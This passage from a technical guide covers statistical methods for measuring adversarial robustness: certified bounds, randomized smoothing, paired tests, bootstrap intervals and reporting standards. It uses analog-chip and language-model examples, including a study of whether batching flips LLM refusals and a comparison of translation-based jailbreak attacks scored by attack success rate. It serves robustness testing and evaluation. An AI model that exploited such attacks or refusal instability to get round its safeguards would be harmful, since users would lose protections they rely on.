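Here ε is the length of the largest change the attacker may make, L is the most that the lead can fall per unit of change, and E is the allowance for rounding, included once for the original input and once for the attacked one. An input that passes can't fail under any permitted change or order of addition, so the test doesn't need to be repeated.

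The check takes milliseconds per input. With 32-bit numbers, allowing for rounding removed few certificates except on the CIFAR-10 model, and extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. With 16-bit numbers, the usual choice for language models, E grew too large for the method to be useful. The proof also covers only fairly simple networks and assumes that the hardware rounds every operation separately. GPU circuits that add several products at once would need their own limit.

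*ProCerDCL* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee for models that a compiler has optimized for particular hardware. It treats the compiled model as a black box and tests random changes to the input. On two real models with 8-bit integers, it reached a conclusion for 199 of 200 inputs. In a separate test with NVIDIA's TensorRT software, the certified distance stayed the same for all 200 inputs on another generation of GPU. A guarantee about random changes is weaker than one about every change, because an attacker doesn't choose at random.

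### A guarantee from repeated passes

Randomized smoothing, the defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, can give a guarantee about every small change from repeated passes alone. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. If the true probability of the most common label is at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, no change shorter than

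R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter which label is most likely. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, a probability of 0.99 gives 2.33, so R is 2.33σ.

The proof relies on knowing the noise exactly. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. An attacker's change to the image moves the cloud without changing its shape, so the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how many copies can switch to another label. If 99% of copies get the right label, at least 91% still will after a change of length σ, and at least 63% after a change of 2σ.

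A tester can't know p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They calculate a lower limit for p_A with an exact binomial interval, which uses the distribution of yes-or-no counts instead of a bell-curve approximation. They accept a 0.1% risk that the guarantee for an image is wrong.

If every copy gets the same label, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound with a smaller allowed risk. Even in this best case, the guaranteed distance grows slowly, from 2.46σ with 1,000 copies to 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

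Researchers have since tried to reduce this computation. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses a small pilot to choose a sample size for each input. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recalculates the limits as results arrive, while keeping them valid, and stops when it has enough results. But *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses 10,000 copies per image.

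In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the passes with a formula that estimates how noise affects the model's scores. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. The formula treats part of the network as linear for small changes, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

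### Why a chip's own noise is not enough

If an analog chip classifies an attacked photograph correctly on 99.9% of passes, that result applies only to that exact photograph. To extend it to a slightly different photograph, as randomized smoothing does, the tester would have to know how the chip's noise affects both. The noise added in randomized smoothing has the same distribution for every input, whereas the effect of read noise depends on the input, drift changes it over time, and its distribution is rarely known exactly.

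A tester can still use smoothing on a noisy chip by deliberately adding Gaussian noise to the inputs. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows the classifier to be random, so the chip's own noise does not invalidate the guarantee. However, the passes must be independent and the chip must behave the same in use as in the test, so slow read noise and drift remain a problem. The tester must also repeat the certification whenever the chip is reprogrammed.

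The added noise can also invalidate the guarantee, because computers round it. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) restores the guarantee by drawing the noisy pixel values directly instead of adding rounded noise to the original values. For hardware that works only with whole numbers, *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) provides a version of the theorem that uses whole-number noise.

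## Compare two configurations whose scores overlap

Suppose an attack's success rate (ASR) averages 40.0% against configuration A and 37.5% against configuration B, and repeated runs of each have a standard deviation (SD) of 2.5 points. B looks more robust, but some runs of B will score worse than some runs of A. Student's t-test judges whether chance could explain the gap. For n independent runs of each configuration,

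t = difference / (SD × √(2/n))

The denominator is the standard error of the difference. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if A and B were equally robust. The table assumes the means and SDs stay the same however many runs the tester makes.

| Runs of each | Standard error of the difference | t | p-value | 95% interval for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
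| 3 | 2.04 | 1.22 | 0.29 | −3.2 to 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 0.04 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 3.87 | 0.0003 | 1.2 to 3.8 |

With three runs each, the data are compatible with A being 3 points more robust. With ten runs each, the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the size of the gap is still very uncertain.

These numbers are correct only if the runs vary in everything the claim covers. Suppose two networks on an analog chip are equally robust, and their scores have an SD of 2 points between programmings and 0.5 between passes. If the tester programs each network once and makes ten passes on each, the t-test will give a significant difference about 87% of the time.

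### Overlapping error bars

With ten runs each, a chart of these results could show any of the following error bars:

| Error bar | A | B | Do they overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 37.5 to 42.5 | 35.0 to 40.0 | Yes |
| 95% confidence interval | 38.2 to 41.8 | 35.7 to 39.3 | Yes |
| One standard error | 39.2 to 40.8 | 36.7 to 38.3 | No |

The p-value is 0.04 in every case, so overlap alone can't show whether the configurations differ. Standard deviations measure the spread of single runs, and you can infer little from them about the means until you know how many runs there were. The 95% intervals show the uncertainty in the means, but requiring that they don't overlap is too strict a test, because it adds the two errors in full when independent errors often partly cancel. If each mean is uncertain by ±w, the difference is uncertain by about ±1.41w, but the intervals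 stop overlapping only when the means are 2w apart.

Scientists often mistakenly believe that two methods are equivalent if their 95% intervals overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority made this mistake about a difference that was significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the same belief among common errors.

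*Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a quick rule for reading charts. If two means each come from at least ten independent measurements and have similar standard errors, they differ significantly when they are more than about three standard errors apart. Here the gap is 3.2 standard errors.

### A real difference with frequent reversals

If a tester runs A and B once each, the gap between the two scores has an SD of 2.5 × √2, or 3.5 points. With a true gap of 2.5 points, the less robust configuration gets the better score about 24% of the time.

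More runs reduce the uncertainty about the two means, so the p-value falls, but the next pair of single runs still has a 24% chance of coming out in the wrong order. A company that runs a configuration millions of times should care about the means. Someone who buys one chip of each type may care more about the 24% chance, if the test runs were on different chips.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) propose reporting the probability that one method beats another in a single paired run. They call a result significant if the confidence interval lies entirely above 50%. They call a significant result meaningful if the upper end of the interval also exceeds a threshold, for which they suggest 75%. In the example, B beats A 76% of the time.

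Counting wins ignores their size, so it takes more data than a t-test. If B wins eight pairs out of ten, the 95% interval for its chance of winning runs from 44% to 97%. If its true chance is 76%, it takes roughly 30 pairs to reliably distinguish that from 50%.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared decision rules in simulations based on five machine-learning tasks. One common rule accepts a new method if its score is better by a fixed margin. They set the margin at about two SDs, the size of a typical published improvement. With single runs, this rule accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same margin reduced false acceptances to below 5% but raised misses to about 90%. The margin was too large, since a gap of only 0.95 SDs is enough for one method to win 75% of the time. Their own rule accepted about 5%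 of methods that were no better and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

### Pair the runs

A tester can often remove some of the noise by running A and B under the same conditions, such as on the same chip within the same hour. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends this for comparing training methods, with each pair of runs sharing a random seed. For two scores X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

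The covariance is positive if conditions that raise one score tend to raise the other. Suppose the paired scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.5. The SD of their difference is then 2.5 points instead of 3.5, and ten pairs give t = 3.16 and a p-value of 0.01. If the correlation is zero, pairing leaves t at 2.24 and raises the p-value slightly, to 0.05, because ten differences give a less certain estimate of the SD than twenty separate scores.

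In a simulation, A and B can also use the same noise draws. Read noise on a real chip can't be matched this way, so pairing on hardware works only for slower influences such as temperature, or for programming errors when both configurations use the same programmed weights.

### Pair the inputs

Both configurations should also face the same inputs. Each will normally need its own attacked version of every input, but the clean originals should match. If there is only one run of each configuration, McNemar's test can then compare them input by input. Here are invented results for 1,000 inputs that both configurations normally classify correctly:

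| | B resists | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 525 | 75 |
| **A fails** | 100 | 300 |

The ASRs are again 40.0% and 37.5%. The 825 inputs with the same result on both configurations say nothing about which is better. If A and B were equally robust, the other 175 should split about evenly, so the test compares 100 with 75:

z = (100 − 75) / √(100 + 75) = 1.89

This gives a p-value of 0.06, whereas a test that treated the two sets of inputs as unrelated would give 0.25. Pairing helps more when the configurations fail mostly on the same inputs. If 340 inputs had fooled both, leaving 60 that fooled only A and 35 that fooled only B, the ASRs would be unchanged but the p-value would be 0.01.

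McNemar's test assumes that noise affects each input independently. That can't be true here, because an SD of 2.5 points is too large for independent noise with 1,000 inputs. With that much noise shared across inputs, and about 175 inputs on which the configurations' results differ, the test would show a significant difference between two equally robust configurations almost half the time. The test is safe for comparing two deterministic platforms, but a tester with a noisy chip first needs enough runs to check for shared noise.

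Wang combines pairing and averaging to compare two language models trained from the same starting point, each of which attempted 500 software tasks. Wang tested the difference in their scores by resampling the tasks. Drawing tasks separately for each model showed no clear winner, but pairing the models by using the same draw for both gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors. Also averaging each model's results over five successive saved versions raised this to 3.5. On HumanEval, either method alone lowers the smallest significant difference only from 11 points to 8, and reaching 2 to 4 points requires both.

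### Resample inputs and runs together

If all ten runs use the same 1,000 inputs, the t-test compares A and B only on those inputs. If the gap between their failure probabilities has an SD of 0.22 across inputs, the choice of inputs adds a standard error of 0.22/√1,000, or 0.7 points. Combining this with the standard error of 1.12 points from the runs gives a total standard error of 1.32 points, and the 95% interval for the gap on new inputs includes zero.

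Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe a general method for this situation, which they call the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. They developed theirs to compare training methods using 25 separately trained copies of a language model, but it works equally well for hardware runs:

1. Put the results for each configuration in a table with one row per input and one column per run.
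2. Draw 1,000 inputs at random, allowing repeats. Use the same draw for both configurations and all runs.
3. Draw ten runs at random for each configuration, again allowing repeats. If the runs were paired, use the same draw for both.
4. Calculate the difference between the two average ASRs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

If B is deterministic, its table has one column and only the inputs vary. If groups of passes on a chip share a programming, the tester should draw whole groups in step 3.

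Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. With three runs, the part of a bootstrap interval that reflects variation between runs is less than half as wide as a t interval. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026), which compares language models trained from three seeds each, therefore accepts a claim only if the bootstrap and t intervals agree.

### When there are many comparisons

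Five equally robust configurations form ten pairs. If the tester compares every pair at the 5% significance level, at least one pair will show a significant difference about 29% of the time.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Each p-value must be below 0.005 here, so the example's 0.04 would no longer be significant. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, then the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. For four comparisons with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.038, only the smallest is significant under Bonferroni's correction, while all four are under Holm's method.

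Dividing the significance threshold by 20 because 20 attack strengths were tested would be far too strict, since ASRs at neighbouring perturbation limits come from the same inputs and usually rise and fall together. It is better to choose one strength before the test and report the others only descriptively. Another option is to reduce the curve of ASR against attack strength to one number, such as the area under it, which Lammie and colleagues use for one of their comparisons.

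### The winner's score is too good

If a tester picks the configuration with the best score, that score probably includes some good luck. The table shows how far, on average, the lowest ASR falls below its true value when all configurations are equally robust and single runs have an SD of 2.5 points.

| Number of configurations | One run of each | Ten runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
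| 5 | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |

Real differences between the configurations make the error smaller. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for normally distributed scores:

overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ

Here σ is the SD of the measured scores across configurations, h is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.54 for ten). If the true ASRs of ten configurations also have an SD of 2.5 points, single runs overstate the winner's ASR by 2.7 points and averages of ten runs overstate it by 0.4.

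Keeping only apparent improvements causes a similar error even with a single candidate. Suppose a new defence lowers robustness by 2.5 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 2.5 points. The defence will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average 1.3 points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on public rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, a score they estimate is 0.9 points too high. To make this estimate, they drew random samples of about 270 tasks, ranked the entries again on each sample, and recorded how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on all 500 tasks. They then scaled this excess down to the size expected with 500 tasks. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025,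 and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. They also recommend publishing each entry's range of plausible ranks alongside the usual ranking, and using tiers to group entries whose ranges overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 entries.

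A tester who controls the experiment can more simply pick the winner from one set of runs and score it on new ones. If the new runs use the same inputs, they remove the bias from picking a configuration that had lucky runs, but the score may still be inflated because those inputs happened to favor the winner. Removing that bias requires new inputs as well.

Choosing the best of several settings also raises an attack's reported score. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that many papers test only a few of an attack's possible settings, and proposes publishing how far the best result exceeds the average over all settings tested. A defender needs to know the best setting because an attacker can choose it, but part of its lead may be luck, and measuring how much requires new runs.

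### The IBM ranking

Lammie and colleagues ranked their five platforms by ASR. The original network was the least robust, followed by the network retrained with added noise and then the simulated digital accelerator. The analog chip was the most robust under all three attacks, and its results closely matched those of its software model. In further simulations, the software model was also more robust than the digital accelerator for a larger image network and a language model.

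The gain at the first step in the ranking came from training, not from noisy hardware, because the original and retrained networks both ran in deterministic software. Mehonic (2025) also found, in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, that this kind of training significantly improves robustness.

The platforms higher in the ranking also made more mistakes on clean images, and the chip made the most, with a clean accuracy of 84.31%. Attack success rate (ASR) excludes images that a platform misclassifies before the attack, so a platform can have a lower ASR simply because its most fragile images were excluded. The table shows how much lower the chip's ASR must be than another platform's for the chip to also have higher robust accuracy.

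| Other platform | Clean accuracy | If its ASR is 20% | If its ASR is 50% | If its ASR is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88.42% | 3.9 points | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Retrained network | 87.80% | 3.3 points | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Digital accelerator | 86.56% | 2.1 points | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

If the ASR gap is smaller than this, the chip classifies fewer attacked images correctly than the other configuration, even though it ranks better on ASR. The correction matters most for weak attacks. In the IBM team's software check, accuracy notably distorted ASR only below 25%, which makes the ASR ranking more believable, but a user who cares about correct answers still needs the robust accuracies.

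The main comparison favours the chip, because only the chip faced attacks built on another platform. The chip still had a lower attack success rate than the digital accelerator under hardware-in-the-loop attacks, but the lack of gradient averaging may have weakened those attacks.

The published error bars are standard deviations over ten repeats, so they don't include variation from the choice of images. At an attack success rate near 50%, a difference between two platforms tested on separate samples the size of the full test set would need to be about 1.5 points to be significant. With samples of 1,000 images, the number used in the hardware-in-the-loop experiment, it would need to be almost 5 points, and no number of repeats on the same images would lower that much. Every platform in that experiment was tested on the same 1,000 images, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference,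 but it would need each platform's result on each image.

The overall order is probably not due to chance, because it held for several attacks and networks. A systematic error is a bigger concern, and repeating the test would not reveal it. The best check would be to attack the chip and the digital accelerator again with averaged gradients, then report robust accuracy as well as ASR.

### Does output noise protect more than weight noise?

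In the IBM team's simulations, a network with only output noise was more robust than one with only weight noise when each type of noise lowered accuracy by 5 points. This held on average under the PGD, Square and OnePixel attacks. The chip and its full software model fell between the two in robustness.

The comparison between the two kinds of noise is fairer than the platform ranking. The two simulated networks have about the same clean accuracy, so they rank in the same order by ASR and by robust accuracy, and the attacks on each were built using that same network. The chip and its software model lost only 4.1 and 3.6 points of accuracy, so their ranks are less informative.

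In a further simulation, Lammie and colleagues mixed the two kinds of noise in different proportions, keeping the accuracy loss at about 5 points, and attacked each mixture with PGD. The area under the ASR curve rose roughly linearly as the share of weight noise increased. Chance would not normally produce such a steady trend, so it is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two settings.

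However, output noise may protect the network partly by corrupting the attacker's gradients. Repeating the PGD comparison with averaged gradients would test this. The answer matters for chip design because Lammie and colleagues expect robustness to fall as analog devices become less noisy, and suggest that designers could add noise on purpose.

### Do batches change refusals?

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, used paired tests to check whether batching changes a language model's refusals. Kadadekar ran each prompt under several batch conditions, always at temperature 0, and counted how often the answer's label changed, for example from refusal to compliance. Three sets of prompts tested safety with harmful requests, jailbreak-style prompts and questions that probe for bias. Three others, which tested knowledge, reasoning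 and truthfulness, served as a control because batching might change all kinds of answers, not just refusals.

The initial study covered 31,410 scored answers from three small models, with batches of up to 32 prompts. Labels changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of the others, which suggested that batching was a particular problem for safety. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged that only 17 were real. The rest were errors by the automatic scorer, which could, for example, label two refusals differently when only their wording differed. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

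The corrected rate is close to the uncorrected rate for the control prompts, so scorer errors could explain most of the original gap. A scorer that looks for fixed phrases gives identical answers the same label, so its errors show up as changes only when batching alters the wording. Scoring multiple-choice questions is less prone to such errors than scoring refusals. The correction is limited because only one person reviewed the answers, and reviewing the changes the scorer flagged can't reveal real changes it missed.

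A larger study of 15 models, with 127,224 records, found no general safety effect. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as the others. The rate for safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the method of safety training did not predict it. The best predictor was how often batching changed the model's wording, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, because a label can't change unless the text does, but the measure is still an easy way to find models that need closer testing.

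The main direction of the changes also reversed. In the initial study, 26 changes were towards unsafe answers and 18 towards safe ones. By McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Across the 15 models, 159 changes were towards safe answers, from compliance to refusal, and 81 were from refusal to compliance.

Kadadekar next tested whether the answer to a prompt depends on the other prompts in its batch, using 14,250 records, and found no overall effect. But the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points, about 29 times the corrected rate in the initial study, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that prompts had shared a batch. Of the 31 changes between safe and unsafe answers, 28 were from safe to unsafe. That split would be very unlikely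 by chance if the changes were independent, but they may not be, because the same prompt may have changed under more than one condition.

In the last experiment, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the initial study. The runs used an NVIDIA H100 and vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Labels changed again for 22 prompts with standard kernels and for none with batch-invariant kernels. The scorer can't have caused this difference, because the model's wording also changed for 25 prompts with the standard kernels and for none with the batch-invariant ones.

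The 40% recurrence rate applies only to prompts that Kadadekar selected because their results had already changed once. Selecting them was a good way to test the cause, since 55 randomly chosen prompts would probably have included no changes. The better estimate of how often batching changes refusals in general is 0.16%.

Scorer errors can distort a ranking of attacks even more than a comparison of batch conditions. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three language models in several ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first, with an ASR of 96.0%, when the scorer checked for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Scorer errors have a larger effect when an attack is judged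 by the best of many responses. A scorer that wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful will mark at least one in a set of 100 harmless responses about 87% of the time.

Measuring an effect as small as Kadadekar's requires a large set of prompts. If batching changes 0.5% of labels and the net shift towards unsafe answers is 0.16 percentage points, a paired test needs about 15,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. A typical safety test with 200 prompts would contain, on average, one changed label.

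## Report the spread so that others can check the result

Other people can check a robustness comparison only if they know what its numbers mean. Ten runs with a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 40.0% and a standard deviation (SD) of 2.5 points can appear in print in three ways:

| Printed result | What follows the ± | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 40.0 ± 2.5 | Standard deviation | Directly from the ten scores |
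| 40.0 ± 0.8 | Standard error | 2.5/√10 |
| 40.0 ± 1.8 | Half-width of the 95% confidence interval | 2.262 × 2.5/√10 |

A reader who knows which measure is reported and the number of runs can convert any of these into the others. Someone who mistakes the standard error of 0.8 for an SD will divide by √10 a second time and get an interval of ± 0.6, a third of the correct width. With three runs instead of ten, the same SD of 2.5 would give an interval of ± 6.2.

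It is safest to report the SD, the interval and the number of runs together. A paper with only ten runs usually has room to print every score as well.

### What each number should carry

Even a correctly labelled SD can mislead if the reader doesn't know how the testers arranged the repeats. These ten invented scores have a mean of 40.0 and an SD of 2.5:

36.9, 37.3, 37.7, 38.2, 38.4, 41.5, 41.9, 42.3, 42.8, 43.0

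A paper could report "n = 10" whether each score came from a separate programming of the chip, or the first five came from passes after one programming and the last five from passes after another. In the first case, the 95% interval is ± 1.8. In the second, a claim about how the chip performs whenever someone programs it rests on only two independent results, 37.7 and 42.3, so the interval is ± 29.

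Each headline number therefore needs:

- the quantity it estimates, such as the average failure rate or the share of inputs that fail at least once in ten tries
- the denominator, including the rule for leaving inputs out
- the number of chips, programmings per chip, passes per programming, attack seeds and inputs
- the meaning of the figure after the ±, and what varied between the repeats

If the testers built the attack once and scored the saved images ten times, the number of attack seeds is one.

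### The platform record

The platform record lists the conditions that someone would need to recreate, or at least compare with their own.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Device | Model and serial number of each chip or GPU, with firmware and driver versions |
| Calibration | The settings, and when the testers last adjusted them |
| Age of the weights | Time since programming at the start and end of each run |
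| Temperature | Readings from the chip itself during the run |
| Software | Versions of the model, server program and attack library, and the kernels in use |
| Precision | Number formats, and the resolution of any analog converters |
| Batch condition | Batch size, how requests arrive, and whether other traffic shares the server |
| Random seeds | Separate seeds for the attack, the choice of inputs and any sampling of tokens |

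For the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, Kadadekar records the GPU, version 0.19.1 of the vLLM server software, 16-bit weights, temperature 0 and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Kadadekar also records that the requests for 46 of the 55 prompts went out simultaneously, while the other nine prompts went in as a single list. The difference matters because a server may not process simultaneous requests in the same batch.

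Lammie and colleagues left many attack settings at their defaults, but they identify the exact version of the attack library, so a reader can look up the defaults. They also describe tuning the input range of each core and the conductance range of each column before writing the weights. A laboratory that skipped this step would test a different configuration.

Outside testers of a commercial language model will have to write "unknown" for most of these items and should add the provider's name.

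### Release the result for every input in every run

From a mean, an SD and the number of independent runs, a reader can calculate a standard error, a confidence interval and an unpaired t-test. Several other useful calculations need the result for each input in each run:

- the risk from an attacker who can try ten times
- a paired comparison with another configuration
- the uncertainty for new inputs
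- the score after removing inputs that turn out to have wrong labels
- the extent to which the same inputs fail after every programming

A simple format has one row for each pass of each input. Each row gives the input's identifier, the chip, the programming, the pass number, the time, the attack seed, whether the input was attacked or clean, the model's answer and, if possible, the raw scores.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to keep full logs because summary statistics are "insufficient on their own". If a language model judges the answers, they should keep its logs too. They should also label each log as a debugging or final run so that nobody later mixes the two.

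Publishing the full logs can cause harm if they contain working attacks or dangerous answers. It can also spoil a benchmark, because developers may train later models on its questions. Testers can avoid both problems by publishing successes and failures under coded identifiers and giving the full text only to vetted researchers.

In their preprint, Lammie and colleagues offer their data and code "upon reasonable request", so readers can work out the missing no-attack control only if the team shares its raw results.

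### A model report

Here is how a team might report an invented test of one analog chip:

> The classifier ran on one analog chip (unit 7, firmware 4.1), which was programmed ten times. Each programming was tested on the same 1,000 images, drawn at random from the test set. ASR is calculated on the 880 that the chip classified correctly on at least 6 of 11 earlier programmings. After each programming, a hardware-in-the-loop PGD attack with a new seed changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. It used 200 steps and 20 passes per gradient, and increasing either in a pilot gave no gain. Each attacked image was scored on ten fresh passes, alternating with ten passes of the original. Testing began 24 hours after each programming, with the chip at 38 to 40 °C. SDs describe the variation between the ten programmings, after averaging over passes. Single passes after the same programming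 had an SD of 0.8 points. The 95% t intervals apply to this chip and these images. Resampling the images as well widens the first interval to 36.8–43.2. The data file contains the result of every pass and the full platform record.

| Quantity | Mean | SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, one try | 40.0% | 2.5 | 38.2 to 41.8 |
| Errors on unaltered images, one try | 1.2% | 0.3 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
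| Difference | 38.8 points | 2.4 | 37.1 to 40.5 |
| ASR, at least one success in ten tries | 55.0% | 2.8 | 53.0 to 57.0 |
| Errors on unaltered images, at least one in ten tries | 6.0% | 0.7 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Difference | 49.0 points | 2.7 | 47.1 to 50.9 |
| Robust accuracy, one try, counting the other 120 images as errors | 52.8% | 2.2 | 51.2 to 54.4 |

The data file would have 176,000 rows and take up only a few megabytes.

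A careless team could describe the same experiment like this:

> Our analog chip is significantly more robust than the digital accelerator. PGD succeeded on 40.0 ± 0.3% of images (n = 100), compared with 43.0% on the accelerator. We ran all experiments at room temperature with default attack settings. Data are available on request.

The figures for the chip are arithmetically correct, but almost every phrase has a fault.

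| Phrase | Fault |
|---|---|
| "significantly" | The team names no test and gives no interval for the difference. |
| "more robust" | Without clean accuracies, nobody can check whether the chip also has higher robust accuracy. |
| "of images" | The denominator is missing. A rate of 40% means 352 successes out of 880 images, or 400 out of 1,000. |
| "± 0.3" | The team doesn't say what this is. It is a standard error that treats 100 passes as independent, and the correct figure for ten programmings is 0.8. |
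| "n = 100" | This hides the arrangement of ten passes after each of ten programmings. |
| "43.0%" | There is no spread, number of runs or number of attack seeds. |
| "room temperature" | The chip may be much hotter than the room. The age of the weights is also missing. |
| "default attack settings" | Defaults differ between libraries and versions, and may not include gradient averaging. |
| "on request" | Readers can't check anything unless the team replies. |

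The careless version also leaves out the errors on unaltered images.

### What the official rules require

Conference rules cover error bars in some detail but hardware variation only briefly. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without its checklist. Under the 2026 version, authors should state "whether the error bar is the standard deviation or the standard error", how they calculated it, what assumptions they made and which sources of variation it captures. They may still answer "no" to the question about error bars if they give a good reason, such as the cost of computing.

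If authors haven't checked that their errors are normally distributed, NeurIPS prefers a "2-sigma" error bar to a claim of 96% confidence. That label can be ambiguous. For the ten runs at the start of this section, it could mean two standard deviations (± 5.0) or two standard errors (± 1.6). Even if scores are normally distributed, the mean ± two standard errors is only a 92% confidence interval with ten runs and an 82% interval with three.

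NeurIPS also tells authors to avoid error bars that extend to impossible values. If five runs have ASRs of 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 4%, the mean is 1.0% and the SD is 1.7 points, so a symmetric one-SD error bar would extend below zero. Printing the five scores instead avoids the problem.

The NeurIPS examples of variation include random initialization and an "overall run with given experimental conditions". The second could include hardware noise, but only if authors think of it. A separate question covers the type of processor, the memory and the running time, so that others know what resources they would need, but not whether another device would give a different score.

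Two other conferences ask about hardware for narrower purposes. Under its 2026 guidelines, IJCAI asks for a clear description of the computing infrastructure when an experiment's running time is critical, which it often isn't in a robustness test. AISTATS asks about hardware only for its own statistics and doesn't show reviewers the answers.

Some researchers think the existing rules already go too far. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, says that a single line about error bars in the 2021 NeurIPS checklist had grown into a long paragraph by 2024. Recht argues that nobody has shown that these rules improve papers, and that people reading results from a 15-question test should just look at the answers. That is reasonable when a single success is what matters, such as the first time a model solves a certain kind of problem, but it doesn't help someone choose between two chips with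 ASRs of 40.0% and 37.5%. Readers also can't look at the answers unless the authors publish them, and Recht criticizes NeurIPS for demanding statistical detail without requiring authors to release their code.

In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to "run multiple trials per item" and report standard errors or intervals. It notes that batching can make answers vary even at temperature 0, and asks evaluators to document the provider and any known serving details. However, the network excludes adversarial testing from the scope of this guidance and doesn't ask evaluators to repeat trials on different devices.

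NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices for language-model tests in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, want NIST to add how much each task's results vary across runs. They argue that developers can target failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks from run to run. They also want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement rather than a setting that evaluators weigh against cost.

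ISO is developing ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is the closest of these documents to the subject, but it was still a draft in 2026, and its public abstract doesn't mention hardware or repeated runs. For now, a team that follows the NeurIPS checklist or the network's guide has to decide for itself whether to report chips, programmings and drift.

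### A reader's checklist

1. What is the quantity, and what is its denominator? A single run's percentage has to match a whole number of inputs. With 200 inputs, scores move in steps of 0.5 points, so 41.3% must have a different denominator or be an average.
2. What changed between the repeats? If a paper on an analog chip says only "n = 10", assume that the testers programmed the chip once.
3. What is the figure after the ±? If there is no label, treat it as a standard error, because that gives the widest interval for the mean.
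4. Is the SD too large for independent noise? For an ASR of 40% on 880 inputs, the limit is 1.7 points, so the SD of 2.5 in the model report must include shared noise.
5. Did the testers strengthen the attack until it stopped improving, and score it on fresh passes?
6. How often do unaltered inputs fail under the same rules?
7. Did both configurations face the same inputs, under the same conditions, with attacks built for each platform?
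8. Does the conclusion go beyond the chips, inputs and conditions in the test?
9. Could someone recalculate the main result from the released data?
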